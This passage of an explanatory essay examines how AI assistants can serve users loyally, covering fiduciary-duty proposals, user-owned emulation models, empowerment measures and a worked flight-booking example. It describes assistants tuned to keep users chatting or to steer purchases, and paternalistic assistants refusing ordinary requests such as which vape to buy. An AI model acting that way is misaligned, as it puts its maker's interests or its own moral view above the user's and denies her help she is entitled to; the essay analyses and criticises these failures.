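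### A legal duty of loyalty

Users can't check everything, so two proposals from 2026 would place more responsibility on developers. Both draw on the law of *fiduciaries*, people such as trustees, doctors and lawyers who must act for someone who depends on their judgement. Lange argues that developers take on this role, and four duties with it, when they design an assistant to present itself as acting for the user and the user comes to rely on it.

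| Duty | What the developer owes the user | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Loyalty** | Never putting its own or a third party's interests above hers | Tuning answers to keep her chatting when that doesn't help her |
| **Care** | Informed judgement, which includes looking for harm | Choosing not to monitor for slow drift |
| **Candour** | Telling her important facts, including later changes | Replacing the model without notice |
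| **Good faith** | Using its power only for purposes that fit the relationship she signed up for | Redesigning the assistant around its own idea of how she should live |

A breach of loyalty doesn't require harm. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from is in breach even if the investment does well. Similarly, a developer that puts its retention targets ahead of users' interests when training an assistant would be in breach even if the woman got the right flight.

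This would make the duty easier to enforce. An investigator could examine what the company trained the assistant to maximise, rather than having to prove harm by showing what she would have bought from an unbiased assistant. Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users, and having outsiders review training. The same reviewers could audit an influence budget. If a company can neither remove a conflict of interest nor keep it from affecting users, it would have to stop the activity.

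The duty of care reduces users' privacy, because developers can find harm that builds up over months only by observing conversations more closely. Lange does not resolve this trade-off.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) bases the duty on assistants' humanlike design. An assistant built to behave like an understanding adviser should meet an adviser's standards by acting in the user's best interests, protecting her information, and disclosing conflicts of interest. If its maker received money from payday lenders, the assistant would have to say so when she asked about loans, or refuse to advise her if the conflict was serious enough. Disclosure may be the weakest part of this duty, since "Sponsored" labels had little effect on people's choices in the e-book experiment.

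A duty to serve someone's best interests can also permit paternalism. If a man asks which vape to buy, an assistant might refuse to answer because vaping is bad for him. Erickson replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. The assistant could warn him and still answer, refusing only egregious requests, such as help with a crime. Erickson suggests weighing how severe and likely the harm is and who would suffer it, but doesn't specify exactly when an assistant should refuse.

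Lange's duty of good faith sets a firmer limit. Suppose a developer decides that people would be better off if its assistant resisted their requests more often. It announces the change, explains why, and goes ahead even though it expects to lose business. Lange says this still breaches good faith, because users never authorised the developer to impose its view of what is good for them. But the duty begins only when people sign up. It would stop a company from making Alice's assistant stricter about her diet after she signed up, but not from launching an equally strict assistant from the start.

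Neither proposal is law. Lange also notes that critics of earlier plans to treat online platforms as fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce the duties at the platforms' scale and feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation.

### A model of one's own

Another way to deal with divided loyalty is to give each user her own models, which emulate her personality, values and preferences, as Gwern (2025) proposes in *Guardian Angels*. The user would decide what is worth doing, and her models would do the work and screen her messages for manipulation. Gwern argues that such a model is trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal", and calls this a weak solution to the principal-agent problem. Gwern accepts that these models wouldn't solve larger alignment problems and rates the essay's argument only as "possible".

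If the user really controlled her model, no airline or advertising team could change its goals, which would remove a major reason for assistants to act against their users. The model could still be wrong about her. It shares her values "by definition" only if the emulation succeeds, and the digital twins in one earlier study captured about a tenth of people's stable leanings on particular questions.

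Even a perfect copy of the man who orders fast food every night might order it too, and come up with the same excuses. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Guardian Angels* objected that people's values and desires aren't consistent, so it's unclear how sharing them makes a model trustworthy. Gwern wants the model to produce what its user would, but at a higher quality. That may be clear enough for an email, but for dinner, someone has to decide whether higher quality means better fast food or a healthier meal.

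Such a model might also be especially hard to check. It would share the user's blind spots and could explain its decisions in words she might have used herself, so she would get no second opinion.

### Keeping options open

An assistant could avoid guessing a user's goals and simply try to keep more futures open to her. Researchers measure this with *empowerment*, which Sturgeon and colleagues define as the mutual information between someone's actions and future states of the world. Roughly, it measures how much her choices determine what happens. If she can reliably bring about any of n outcomes and chooses each equally often, her empowerment is

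log₂ n bits.

With a fixed ticket, she can fly or stay at home, so she has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. If she can switch the ticket among seven flights, she has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits. The assistant could prefer the flexible ticket without modeling her preferences about legroom or lunch.

Flexible tickets usually cost more, though, and this measure counts options regardless of quality. Seven flights that all miss the lunch would score higher than three that include the right one. A related measure, *power*, is based on how well someone could pursue many different goals. It would give more weight to useful options, but a designer has to choose the goals, and a list of goals the user might plausibly have is already a simple user model.

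People also delegate because they want fewer choices. Alice asked her assistant to refuse fast food, and an assistant that maximised her options would never agree to that. Keeping options open makes most sense when the assistant has little information and a mistake would be hard to undo.

### One errand from start to finish

For her next trip to Chicago, the woman could combine several of these checks. She could ask for a Friday flight with one bag, for at most $170 in total. She could also tell the assistant to ask her if the choice depends on something it doesn't know, and to report the flight, the full price and any extras.

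The limit rules out the $260 seat, regardless of her receipts, and the $124 nonstop, which costs $184 with a bag. In the earlier experiment, a price limit also removed most of the steering by wealth. The $89 ticket costs $149 with a bag and leaves at 5:50 a.m., so the $139 fare is better. If the $165 afternoon fare also includes a bag, two sensible options remain: the $139 flight, which lands before lunch, and the $165 flight, which lets her sleep. The assistant asks whether she has plans at midday. She says she is meeting a friend, so it books the $139 flight.

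She then opens the airline's confirmation and checks the date, the bag and the total, because the assistant's own report could be wrong. None of this would reveal a cheaper flight the assistant missed. To catch one, she should occasionally search for herself and decide what she would book before reading the assistant's recommendation.

While she is there, she looks at the assistant's list of her preferences. Extra legroom is still on it, with six receipts cited as evidence. She changes the entry to "extra legroom when my employer is paying".
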